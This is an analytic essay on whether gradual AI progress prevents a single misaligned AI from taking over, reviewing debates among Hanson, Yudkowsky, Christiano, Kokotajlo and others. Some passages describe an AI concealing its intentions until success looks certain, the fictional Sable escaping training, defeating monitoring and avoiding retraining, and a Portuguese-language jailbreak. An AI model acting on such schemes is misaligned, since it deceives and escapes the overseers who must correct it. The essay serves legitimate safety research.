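# Continuous takeoff and the crowded-world argument against unilateral AI takeover

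## What the crowded-world argument says

The crowded-world argument is a case against the fear that a single AI system could become so capable, so quickly, that it takes lasting control of the world against everyone else. In AI safety, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Much of the early writing pictured one AI taking off in a largely unchanged world. According to the crowded-world argument, if ability rises gradually, the first AI strong enough to overpower today's world will instead face many slightly weaker AI systems, and defences that people have built with those systems' help and tested on earlier failures.

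A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its developers and users would reject. The fear is that such an AI could carry out a *unilateral takeover*, in which one system, or a set of its copies, seizes control of the world and keeps it. Defenders of the crowded-world argument rely on different parts of it, but the full argument has five premises.

1. AI ability rises in small steps, so each new system is only somewhat more capable than the ones before it.
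2. Several developers stay close to the front.
3. People put weaker AI to work on defence before stronger AI arrives.
4. A small gap in ability gives only a small advantage in a conflict.
5. Enough of the other AI systems, and of the people and institutions using them, resist a takeover attempt.

Conclusion: no single AI can take over the world alone.

### How the premises fit together

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on the first premise under the name "approximate continuity". The company assumes that general AI ability will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It therefore concludes that its safety methods do not have to withstand arbitrarily capable AI.

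The crowded-world argument needs rivals near the front as well as small steps, since one developer could advance by small steps while everyone else stood still. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, records early agreement about what keeps rivals level between two people who agreed on little else. The economist Robin Hanson listed conditions that bring competitors closer together: information leaks between them, shared technical standards, and a need for one another's inputs. He also listed conditions that drive them apart, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He focused mostly on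 that feedback and the cumulative advantage it could bring.

The third premise explains why a crowd of weaker systems would be an obstacle to takeover. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), pointed out that if each AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, it is also only slightly better than the AIs that people use to watch it. Developers could then catch systems that pursue the wrong goals, shut them down and learn from the episode. Barnett expected such failures to look more like a bad product release, such as Windows Vista, than sudden world domination. But once defenders have an AI of a given ability, they still need time to put the defences it makes possible into use, and this *hardening time* can be long even when the AI is good. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that better methods for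 finding software flaws would not help much without an existing system for sending out digitally signed patches.

Barak's essay also contains one of the plainest recent statements of the fourth premise, that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak notes that North Korea, moved two hundred years into the past with its present nuclear arsenal, might well have ruled the world. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak then imagines intelligence as a stock of computing power divided among attackers, defenders and people with ordinary commercial purposes. Smarter machines multiply what each group can do, but the present balance can survive as long as the defenders' share outweighs the attackers'. Barak concedes that intelligence may not help attack and defence equally, so the safe ratio could change. Critics contest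 this step, from a small gap in ability to a small gap in power, more than any other.

The fifth premise concerns the goals of other AI systems rather than their ability, because systems nearly as capable as the one attempting a takeover are no obstacle if they stand aside or join in. It corresponds to Barak's requirement that enough of the world's machine intelligence actually works for the defenders. Smooth technical progress cannot guarantee this, because a hundred systems at nearly the same level could all have acquired the same flaw in training.

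### Four questions about takeoff

Arguments about takeoff often go wrong because people use "slow" and "fast" to mean several different things. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) sorts the definitions by several criteria, including how long a takeoff lasts, the shape of its curve and whether it is local or global. The crowded-world argument raises four questions that need separate answers.

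The first is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, as given in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), runs from slow (decades or centuries) through moderate (months or years) to fast (minutes to days). Tom Davidson used different end points in a report for Open Philanthropy. In his definition, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them.

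In a *continuous takeoff*, each new AI system is only somewhat more capable than the ones before it, however quickly they follow each other. Barnett illustrates this with a family of image-generating programs that produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, though no project along the way was far better than the last. Google DeepMind likewise measures continuity against inputs rather than time. If AI begins to supply much of the research effort, progress per month can accelerate sharply while progress per unit of effort stays smooth.

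A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sudden one, because AI contributes to AI research at every stage, whereas in a sudden takeoff developers get little help from it until near the end. The forum writer Raemon argued this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), while objecting to the use of "slow" to mean "smooth".

A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Suppose that AI systems do most AI research and that a new generation appears every week, each 10% more capable than the last on some agreed scale. No step is large, but over a year the steps multiply to about 140-fold. The leader would always be roughly twelve times as capable as a developer six months behind. If each generation took a year instead, the same six-month delay would leave a gap of about 5%. The two takeoffs are equally smooth, but they differ in how much capability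 grows during the leader's *time lead*, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

A further question is how many actors share the takeoff, where an actor is whoever directs the AI. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, points out that copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners might control different copies. A single actor can also dominate a slow takeoff. Suppose one state controls the supply of advanced chips for twenty years, and its AI improves by 30% a year while everyone else's improves by 15%. No single year's progress is surprising, but by the end the leader's systems are nearly twelve times as capable as its rivals'. Barnett's historical parallel is the rifle, which improved a little each decade but still gave countries rich enough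 to manufacture it a large advantage over those that were not.

The last question is whether the wider world changes before the strongest AI appears. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for this in 2018 that has become the standard definition of "slow takeoff". As quoted by AI Impacts, it counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's history of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, and an economy growing that fast would be using AI in most sectors.

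That makes the test a reasonable sign that the world has changed, but it doesn't answer the other three questions well. One company could own all the AI behind a four-year doubling. As Yudkowsky has objected, AI ability could also rise smoothly without showing up in output if regulators kept weaker systems off the market. And a world might fail the test even though its security agencies and software firms already used weaker AI thoroughly, which matters more for resisting a takeover than the state of the wider economy.

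### Where the argument came from

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it keeps them to itself until it can suddenly "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s in order to use better tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

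Yudkowsky thought that AI would break this pattern. People have improved their sciences and tools, but the brain that does the inventing has stayed the same. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part, so its improvements would make it better at improving itself. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

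The two disagreed mainly about what they called locality, meaning whether rapid growth would happen inside one project or across a whole sector. By the end of the exchange, Hanson had identified this as the "real sticking point". Speed was a smaller point of difference, since Hanson thought past trends pointed to a transition, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content that developers can share, the whole sector may advance quickly with no project far in front. One project could pull away if there were many deep design insights close together for it to find. Hanson considered a case in which twenty insights each doubled a system's effectiveness, multiplying it by about a million in total, and thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

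Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied a term that became central to later discussion. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that this is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. In Grace's summary, a project gains such an advantage if its ability is far enough ahead of other projects', and a faster takeoff widens the gap. Bostrom also saw that a rival already under way may not prevent this, because if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just after the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

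Christiano wrote a short reply for the same commentary that already contains much of the crowded-world argument. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their makers earn more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the world. It might only need to control one well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a sophisticated AI might indeed do well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014, but that it would be surprising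 if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. The argument now depended mainly on the world's defences rather than the size of its economy, and this has largely remained true. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument's conclusion concerns one AI acting alone. Yudkowsky raised this limitation in December 2008, remarking that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If the AIs placed no value on people, they could easily agree to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would endanger those institutions by turning on humans. This gives the AIs a reason for restraint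 but does not show that they would be unable to take over together, and a joint takeover remains compatible with the first four premises.

People could also lose control without any AI attempting to seize it. Alexander observes that in a gradual takeoff, political and economic competition shapes the outcome more than any single agent does, so people have many chances to influence events but no one is really in a position to steer them. Firms and governments might hand over one decision after another because their competitors had done so. Having rival AI systems would not prevent this, because competition drives the process.

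Misuse by people is a separate danger. Barak sets aside mass surveillance and the strengthening of authoritarian governments as harms that technical safety measures alone cannot address. Barnett allows that a single nation or company might pull far ahead in a continuous takeoff and exploit its lead. A government in that position would already have an army, a territory and a tax base, so it might need a much smaller lead in AI than a rogue system would.

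An AI that fails to take control could still do damage. Barak holds that there is no absolute level of intelligence above which one misaligned AI spells doom, but accepts that such an AI could cause massive harm.

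## The dispute over whether small gaps in ability mean small gaps in power

Christiano made the fullest case for a gradual takeoff in a February 2018 essay. He took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, whose version had lost some relevance. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about what a *superintelligence*, an AI far beyond people in almost every field, could do, but disagreed about what the world would be like when it arrived.

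The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Growth would pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. Christiano expected years, rather than months or decades, between AI that could bring 50% growth and AI that could bring 100%.

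Christiano argued that the incentive to invest would produce slightly weaker AI first. Suppose that training an AI able to take over the world would cost $10 billion. Six months earlier, in his view, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum on an AI that could merely transform the world, because the spender would collect six months of absurd profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a large military advantage and used it to seize what the later project owned. If this is right, the world will never be unprepared for the strongest AI, because somebody will already be using something nearly as good.

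In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage and then argued about it with Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky disputes what Christiano infers from the claim that a slightly worse AI will come first, but hardly disputes the claim itself.

### Precursors with little effect

Yudkowsky thought it invalid to assume that a design with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the impact. He argued that technology has to turn into cognitive ability, and ability into effects on the world, and that either conversion can be very uneven. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a cryptocurrency that had 95% of its ideas and carried 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but they did not build one that flew 80% slower.

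Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first nuclear pile, which physicists built at the University of Chicago. In a pile, each splitting atom sets off an average of *k* further splittings. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. An almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one, but it was useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky expected a similar threshold for AI that improves AI, above which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

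Christiano replied that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. At some point AI makes the whole research community, people and machines together, twice as productive. Productivity might double again six months later, and again three months after that. AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, long before it could double its own ability in ten seconds. If some AI could go from modest to overwhelming in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have got there first.

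The physics of a nuclear pile is consistent with both positions. As *k* passes 1, the eventual output changes completely, but the speed of growth changes only a little. A pile needs about 690 generations to double its output at 1.001 and about 350 at 1.002, so a mild chain reaction does come before a violent one. The open question is how long the mild stage would last for AI. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano took "before" to mean five years before, when it could as well mean five days. He reasoned that people went from mediocre at improving their thinking to barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, and that the mediocre stage for AI might similarly last only a month or an hour. Christiano guessed that AI at the crossover would take about a year to double its impact. Neither estimate was derived from a worked model of AI research.

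Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano attributed the break to increased spending, because the best earlier programs were largely the work of single programmers and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He predicted that playing strength plotted against research spending would show no great break, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail. On this view, sudden gains come where nobody has spent much, and by the time AI becomes dangerous the whole industry will have spent trillions of dollars looking for them.

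Yudkowsky replied that a heavily funded field can still have neglected approaches. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about fifteen people with access to a corporation's chips was building anything similar. Somebody could likewise spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He added that even in chip manufacturing, where rivals do invest billions in the same direction, the Taiwanese company TSMC had an advantage that nobody shared. Christiano granted part of this, saying that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

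### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano has called the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what Yudkowsky calls the "brain tech", but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. If the AI just below the dangerous one in ability compares to it as a chimpanzee does to a human, it will do little to help defend anyone.

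Christiano answered that evolution selects for individual reproduction, and that a trait it does not select for, such as the ability to do science in groups, can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he argued that they will find whatever makes a system useful as early as they can, and usefulness will then rise smoothly. He added that if such an accidental leap was fairly likely in advance, observing one tells us little about the nature of intelligence.

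Yudkowsky thought this missed the lesson. He argued that natural selection needed to add only a modest number of genes to turn an animal adapted to chimpanzee problems into one that could build nuclear plants, so designs must exist in which a small change brings a wide range of new abilities. Developers might come across such a design before their shallower systems had changed the economy. Christiano's distinction between the two kinds of selection gives a reason to think that developers will pass through useful intermediate systems on the way, but it doesn't rule out an early discovery of this kind. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's reasoning assumes a particular relation between effort and results which nobody has demonstrated.

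The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows how much a small change in design can do, but it is weak evidence about how long one party could keep such a change to itself. Chimpanzees had no way to copy what worked in the human line, and the two lineages had millions of years to diverge. An AI developer six months behind, however, can hire the leader's staff, read its publications and study its products.

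### An incentive that switches on suddenly

Yudkowsky also objects that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its skill at concealment grows smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from the people running it will not attempt a takeover, because it might be caught. It will act once it is certain it can hide everything.

For example, suppose a misaligned AI counts a successful takeover as a gain of 1 and exposure as a loss of 9. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. Successive systems with chances of 70%, 80% and 88% would all behave well, and the next one, at 92%, would attempt a takeover. The early signs might even look reassuring, because a weaker AI that half understands its situation will avoid some of the actions its operators would object to. Yudkowsky expected the operators to conclude that they had built a good AI.

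Christiano did not address this point in the exchange. His general principle is that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the dangerous one, but it does not establish whether they would try. A partial answer is that weaker AIs will misjudge their chances, and people will learn from the ones that act too early and fail. But an AI good enough to take over the world would presumably also be good at estimating its odds, so such mistakes should become rarer as AIs approach that level.

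The objection mainly weakens the crowded-world argument's claim that people can test defences on earlier failures, because the most informative failures may never happen. Rival AI systems and defences that people have built for other reasons still lower any attacker's chance of success. They delay the switch to attacking but give no extra warning of it.

### Institutions that hold weaker AI back

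A slightly worse AI can't transform the world if people refuse to use it. Yudkowsky observed that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time, because the rest of the time goes on approvals. A company close to building a world-ending AI might be able to use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Approvals would also delay houses, aeroplanes and medicines. Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until the day everybody died.

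Christiano saw more room in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He expected some governments to forbid such things but thought it improbable that all of them would. Yudkowsky countered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, even though they would greatly raise output. Christiano thought AI could in any case reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by absorbing what companies already spend on technology research.

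He also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and that barrier then disappeared. The ability that had gone unused until then would all come into use at once. The crowded-world argument has a similar weakness, because weaker AI protects nobody until somebody deploys it for defense. Yudkowsky cited the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of slow institutions, since governments neither hurried their drug regulators nor scrambled to build more vaccine factories. How quickly defenders act in other fields has to be judged from the historical record. Military and intelligence agencies, at least, do not need a regulator's permission to use a new tool, whereas drug companies do.

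This part of the debate made the two views hard to tell apart in advance. Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky did not predict AI products earning fortunes out of nowhere, because he expected bureaucracy to stop them. The closest they came to a common test was 10% growth in a single year. Yudkowsky said that if AI had clearly caused it, he would accept that it looked like the start of Christiano's forecast.

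### Economic output as a gauge of readiness

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that economic output is a poor measure whichever side is right. He holds that the event that matters for AI risk is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Advances in AI lead to both this point and faster economic growth, but each follows after its own delay and may depend on different AI abilities. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

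In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A misaligned AI faces a shorter delay, because it only has to neutralise its opposition. By then, many people may know about the danger, several projects may be close to the frontier, and visible accidents may have occurred. Takeoff would then be gradual in every way that matters for safety, even though economic statistics would still look ordinary.

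Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the world's oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution conventionally begins in 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Much of the world had decisively lost control a century or more before the economic change that people associate with European power.

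The precedent supports the claim about timing, but it is a poor model of a unilateral takeover. Several European states competed throughout, often at war, and none gained sole control. The case fits a joint loss of control better, because the rivalry between these states did not protect weaker societies from them.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. One of his reasons was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms can deploy a system in the months or years before a substantially better one replaces it. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first, but allowed that it could come years after growth had sped up.

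### The 2025 book and the story of Sable

The dispute resumed in September 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI owned by a company called Galvanic. Its engineers leave it to think overnight for sixteen hours with a new method that runs many lines of thought in parallel. Sable finds a way around the training meant to keep it from escaping, gets out and takes over the world.

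Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sharp jump in AI ability but never defends one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test, so it cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier replies that this follows only if present AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from studying them. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people get more than one try. The review also cites Yudkowsky's old prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. AI has spent years there, and Yudkowsky has since agreed that he was wrong about how long it would take.

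Max Harms (2025), a researcher at MIRI, replied that the book's case does not need runaway self-improvement, and that its story deliberately leaves it out until Sable already controls the planet. Harms also argued that continuous progress need not be slow, since *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still ended with an explosion in AI ability. To defend the claim that humanity has only one shot, Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. Earlier spacecraft provide relevant experience, but there is only one real attempt to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt may teach people something, but it does not give them experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

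In reply, Collier withdrew the claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion in the classic sense, but kept the claim that it needs a radical discontinuity. More importantly, Collier argued that taking over the world is "a two-place function" that depends on both the AI and the world. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but still cannot seize control alone. Engineering a biological weapon, for example, may take rounds of slow laboratory experiments that intelligence cannot replace. What happens in that range depends on how people, and people working with other AIs, respond. Unlike the mass of Harms's asteroid, which is fixed, the strength an AI needs for a takeover rises as defences improve.

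Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended Sable as fairly ordinary AI progress. He pointed out that in the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable had fallen into traps set during its earlier safety training. The leap rests on three technical advances by human engineers, comparable in size to the improvements between real generations of models. Habryka thought reality would probably be somewhat smoother, but he put the story at around the 80th percentile of strangeness, well short of magic.

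Another commenter identified the remaining discontinuity in the story, which occurs when Sable develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring tools. The commenter noted that these effects need not go together, since an update could make an AI's reasoning unreadable to the tools without making the AI more capable. The book gives a real example of safeguards failing to carry over. Companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this training by asking in Portuguese. So even if AI improves smoothly, a small gain in ability can greatly weaken a safeguard that relied on some feature of the old system that the new one lacks.

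That is a strong point against relying on one company's monitoring. It is weaker against the crowded-world argument, because Sable would also have to get past outsiders whose defences do not depend on reading its thoughts. Collier also asked why every copy of Sable in the story should stay loyal to the others throughout the takeover.

### Superintelligence in today's world or a changed one

Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), distinguishes two claims that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats as one. The first is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to this claim. The second is that everyone will die if anybody builds it at all. To get from the first to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares must show either that superintelligence will arrive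 in a world much like today's, or that the changes before then won't matter.

Shlegeris thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the claim that changes before superintelligence will not matter, and says the book offers almost no argument for it. He says that superintelligence might be decades away, that pretty powerful AI might be available for some time before it, and that researchers would be much more used to seeing AIs take unintended actions with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. But he does not think gradual progress is enough. In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable. Shlegeris thinks Galvanic would in practice have increased Sable's parallel thinking in steps, but that the outcome probably still would not have been good if the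 company was as careless as he expects real ones to be.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism with more emphasis on AI labour. He argues that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, people would have to align or control an AI somewhat weaker than a superintelligence, then work with it to align the next one, and so on up. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, which he considers dangerously high, and he wants society to be able to slow AI development.

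Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that gradual progress would help in the way that having ten years instead of one would have helped an alchemist trying to turn lead into gold. He considered the work people could do in that time relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given that near-human AIs would contribute labour and controlling them might gain people extra time. Bensinger's analogy leaves out this help, because alchemists had no growing supply of increasingly good chemists. But using each generation of AI to help with the next carries a risk that alchemists did not face, because a secretly misaligned generation may pass the fault on to its successor.

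### Whether the world has already changed

Since *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, participants in the debate have begun to apply Christiano's ideas to the present. One forum commenter argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had not even visibly affected it. If so, the steady progress of recent years is not evidence for either side. Another replied that takeoff had begun in a form few people had foreseen. Existing systems surpass most people in some areas and already speed up programming and mathematics, but they lack some abilities that earlier writers assumed would come with these strengths.

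The first commenter replied that Christiano's 2018 essay was meant to argue that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. The commenter thought the world had clearly not reached that state, so anyone who believes that takeoff has begun, or that superintelligence is only a few years away, should call it a *fast* takeoff in Christiano's terms. Another participant in the wider debate offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first, arguing that AI ability was growing much faster than the economic value people got from it.

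Christiano had seen the tension himself. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that if self-expanding machinery were consuming the solar system by 2025, his forecast would have been wrong. If things only felt "crazy" by then, he said, much would depend on what that meant. The signs he named were hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing and soaring valuations for AI companies. These are signs of investment, which can appear years before world output changes, so they could all be present in a world that still fails the four-year test.

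The crowded-world argument depends on the defences in use when an AI attempts a takeover, which neither investment nor output quite measures. AI can be well established in programming while hospitals, power companies and small governments have barely begun to use it to protect themselves. Protection may well vary between targets, and an attacker can choose which one to attack.

### Which parts of the inference hold

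Yudkowsky's criticism does the most to weaken the inference that nearly equal technology has nearly equal effects. Christiano himself calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception, and the inference is no longer safe as a general rule. It remains plausible where many well-funded groups are trying to improve the same kind of performance, so the fourth premise of the crowded-world argument depends partly on the second, that several developers stay near the front. Yudkowsky's point about incentives is also largely unanswered, so defenders should not count on learning from a series of failed takeover attempts. Kokotajlo's argument implies that economic growth cannot be relied on as the sign that the world is ready.

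Collier, Shlegeris and MacAskill have weakened the inference that because some AI will be the first that could take over, nobody will be prepared for it. As Harms says, there may well be such a first AI, but how strong it has to be depends on what people have done with its predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think those predecessors will make too little difference to prevent a takeover. If safeguards fail without warning, that is a reason to think the company that built the AI will be unprepared, but a weaker reason to think everybody else will be.

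Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI comes first still holds, but by itself it matters very little, because the effect depends on how much earlier that AI comes. Five years would give rivals time to copy it and defenders time to use it, while five days would give them almost none, however smooth the curve. Most defences would need less time than Christiano's guess of about a year, but more than Yudkowsky's guess of a month or an hour.

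## Simple models of a lead and how much continuity the argument needs

A few simple models make it possible to calculate how much a lead of five years or five days is worth, though they leave out most of politics and engineering.

### Hoarded and shared ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, which resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He judged that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the world's combined forces of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster,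 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years. A lead of that length should then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

The usual objection is that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes them or hoards them. A project can use every public idea plus its own hoard. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader hoards 100, and each of twenty rivals hoards 50. Together the rivals hoard 1,000 ideas, ten times as many as the leader, but each can use only 1,050, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the difference widens.

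Hoarding discoveries works only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up 10- or 100-fold along with research, because people working in ordinary companies and governments would still be doing the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. He also did not expect a shortage of money to force the leader to sell its secrets early, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense. He thought an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy such as Britain's, which had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more, even in a takeoff of Christiano's kind.

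In the accompanying story, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This conversion is generous, because at 10 to 100 times the historical speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years his argument requires.

He also considered a coalition against the leader. He thought that sharing AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because progress depends on rare individuals talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would count as another project. But if that project includes most of the world's developers, its victory is hardly a unilateral takeover.

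### Two cars on a ramp

The main flaw in Kokotajlo's argument, which he acknowledged in a 2021 retraction, was that it treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead in time. He illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every signpost three seconds after the first.

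The same holds for two AI projects that share nothing, provided each one's research speed depends only on what it already knows. The follower repeats the leader's history after a fixed delay, so a one-year lead stays one year long, even as the leader gains more ideas that the follower lacks.

Public research shortens the leader's lead in time. Kokotajlo imagined that the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from published work. Public research then acts like a strong wind behind two racing cars, slightly increasing the distance between them but greatly reducing the gap in seconds. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower picks up 200 ideas a year, mostly from public sources. The leader is then six months ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold and the leader still has only 100 extra ideas, the follower can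 catch up in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas to itself.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a widely shared takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He now thought that a strong automatic force works against a decisive strategic advantage wherever many projects contribute to progress, but he was still puzzled that history contains so many rapid takeovers and upsets.

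The retraction leaves part of the danger in place. One reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model based on ideas would probably be better than his own, which simply assumed that the time lead needed for a takeover shrinks as progress speeds up. If the reader was right, a project whose lead stayed at six months, or even fell to three, could still become much stronger relative to its nearest rival.

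### From a time lead to a capability gap

If two developers' abilities grow along the same path, with the follower a time *L* behind, the *capability gap* (here the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's) is the factor by which the leader's ability grew during the last *L*.

Suppose ability grows exponentially, sixfold every year, and *L* is six months. The gap is then a factor of 6^0.5, or about 2.4. It stays at 2.4 as long as the growth rate and *L* stay the same, however able both developers become.

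If growth runs ten times faster, ability rises sixfold every five weeks. If the follower is still six months behind, the gap is a factor of 6^5, or about 7,800. If the time lead also shrinks tenfold, to 18 days, the gap is again a factor of 2.4. The two cases differ only in whether the follower's efforts to catch up have accelerated as much as the leader's research.

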